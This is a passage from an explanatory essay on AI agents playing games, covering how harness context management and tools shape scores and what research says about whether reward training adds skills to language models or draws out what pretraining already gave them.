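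Context is the text that a model can take into account at one time. A long game produces more text than fits, so some of it must be removed or condensed. Suppose an agent discovers on its twentieth move that stepping on a blue square opens a door. If the harness discards the oldest text, the discovery may be gone by move 300, when the agent needs it. If the harness keeps a summary, one sentence is enough to preserve the discovery. The agent can then build on what it found, even though the model is no better at discovering things than it was without the summary.

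The score from the standard harness is better for comparing models, because the harness is the same for every model. The other score is a better guide to what people can get from this model with the best available software. The two scores can't be used to divide the credit between the model and the harness, because the harness can't win games without a model. Running other models with equally good context management would show whether it helps them as much. It would also be useful to know whether anyone adjusted the context management for games of this type, since some of the improvement would then come from people's knowledge of the test.

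A harness can also do part of the playing. Binksmith's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* describes seven agents, including GPT-5, that each had an ordinary computer and a week to complete as many games as possible. They completed none. In Claude Plays Pokémon, the model has tools made for that game, including one that finds routes. The games differed as well as the tools, so this is not a controlled comparison. But when Claude uses the pathfinding tool to cross a cave, the model chooses only the destination and ordinary software finds the route. In *Arc Raiders* the division is nearly the reverse, because rules written by people determine the destination and a trained policy controls the walking.

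### Does reward training add skill or draw it out?

Claude and Grok differ in both pretraining and reward training, as do Opus and Haiku. To isolate the effect of reward training, researchers compare a model with its base model, the version from before reward training.

Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, used rewards to train language models to play chess. A separate network already trained on chess scored each move, so a decent move could receive some reward even if it wasn't the best. This often worked better than an all-or-nothing reward, but every model stopped improving far below expert level. Hwang and colleagues found evidence that the models' understanding of chess was too poor before this training, and suggest that reward training alone may not be able to make up for it.

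AlphaZero learned chess from reward without any pretraining, but it had a network designed for board games, a search program and an enormous amount of practice. The result for language models therefore applies to their kind of network and the amount of training they received, and doesn't set a general limit on what reward can do.

Yue and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case that reward training mostly draws out what is already there, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a model solves a problem in a proportion $p$ of attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

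$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. With 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve all ten. Reward training then raises its success rate to 90% on eight of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other two. The average score with one attempt per problem rises from 5% to 72%, but the number of problems solved within 256 attempts falls from ten to eight.

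Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, reward-tuned models did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models did better when both had many. This is unsurprising, since the policy-gradient rule makes some answers more likely and others therefore less likely. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, could extend the range of problems it could solve.

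Small changes in the success rate per move compound, so they matter more in a long game than in a short problem. In a game that takes 20 correct moves in a row, a base model that gets each move right half the time will win about one game in a million. If reward training raises the rate per move to 95%, the model will win more than a third of its games. The base model could already make every one of those moves, but it would almost certainly not win in a thousand attempts. Whether training has added a skill or drawn out an existing one depends on whether the skill is defined as making a move or winning the game.

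Several later experiments found gains of this kind. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a model with rewards for much longer than usual and on more varied tasks. It learned to solve some problems that the base model never solved in any of its attempts. (After 256 failures, the true rate could still be about 1%.)

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) gives stronger evidence, because the researchers controlled what the model had learned beforehand. They invented functions that change strings of letters, which could not have appeared in its pretraining data, and taught it each one separately. Then they rewarded it for correctly applying one function to the result of another. The model learned to handle combinations it had not been trained on, including longer chains than any in its reward training. It could also combine the skills needed for a different task, as long as it already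 had each skill. Training it to imitate correct answers to the same problems produced neither ability.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) helps explain why the results differ. The researchers pretrained their own models on artificial problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Reward training increased what a model could solve in 128 attempts only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the practice problems were just beyond what the model could already reliably do. Problems that were too easy left little new to learn, and the model never solved the ones that were too hard, so there were no successes to reward.

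So reward training can add skills, at least by combining pieces the model already has. The evidence that it can supply missing pieces is much weaker for language models, and the chess result counts against the idea. On this view, Eko's knowledge of bowling came from pretraining, while its ability to keep issuing valid commands and checking the results for 30 hours probably owes a lot to reward training on long software tasks. Running Opus 4.7's base model on the same island, with the same files and commands, would test that guess, but only Anthropic can do this.
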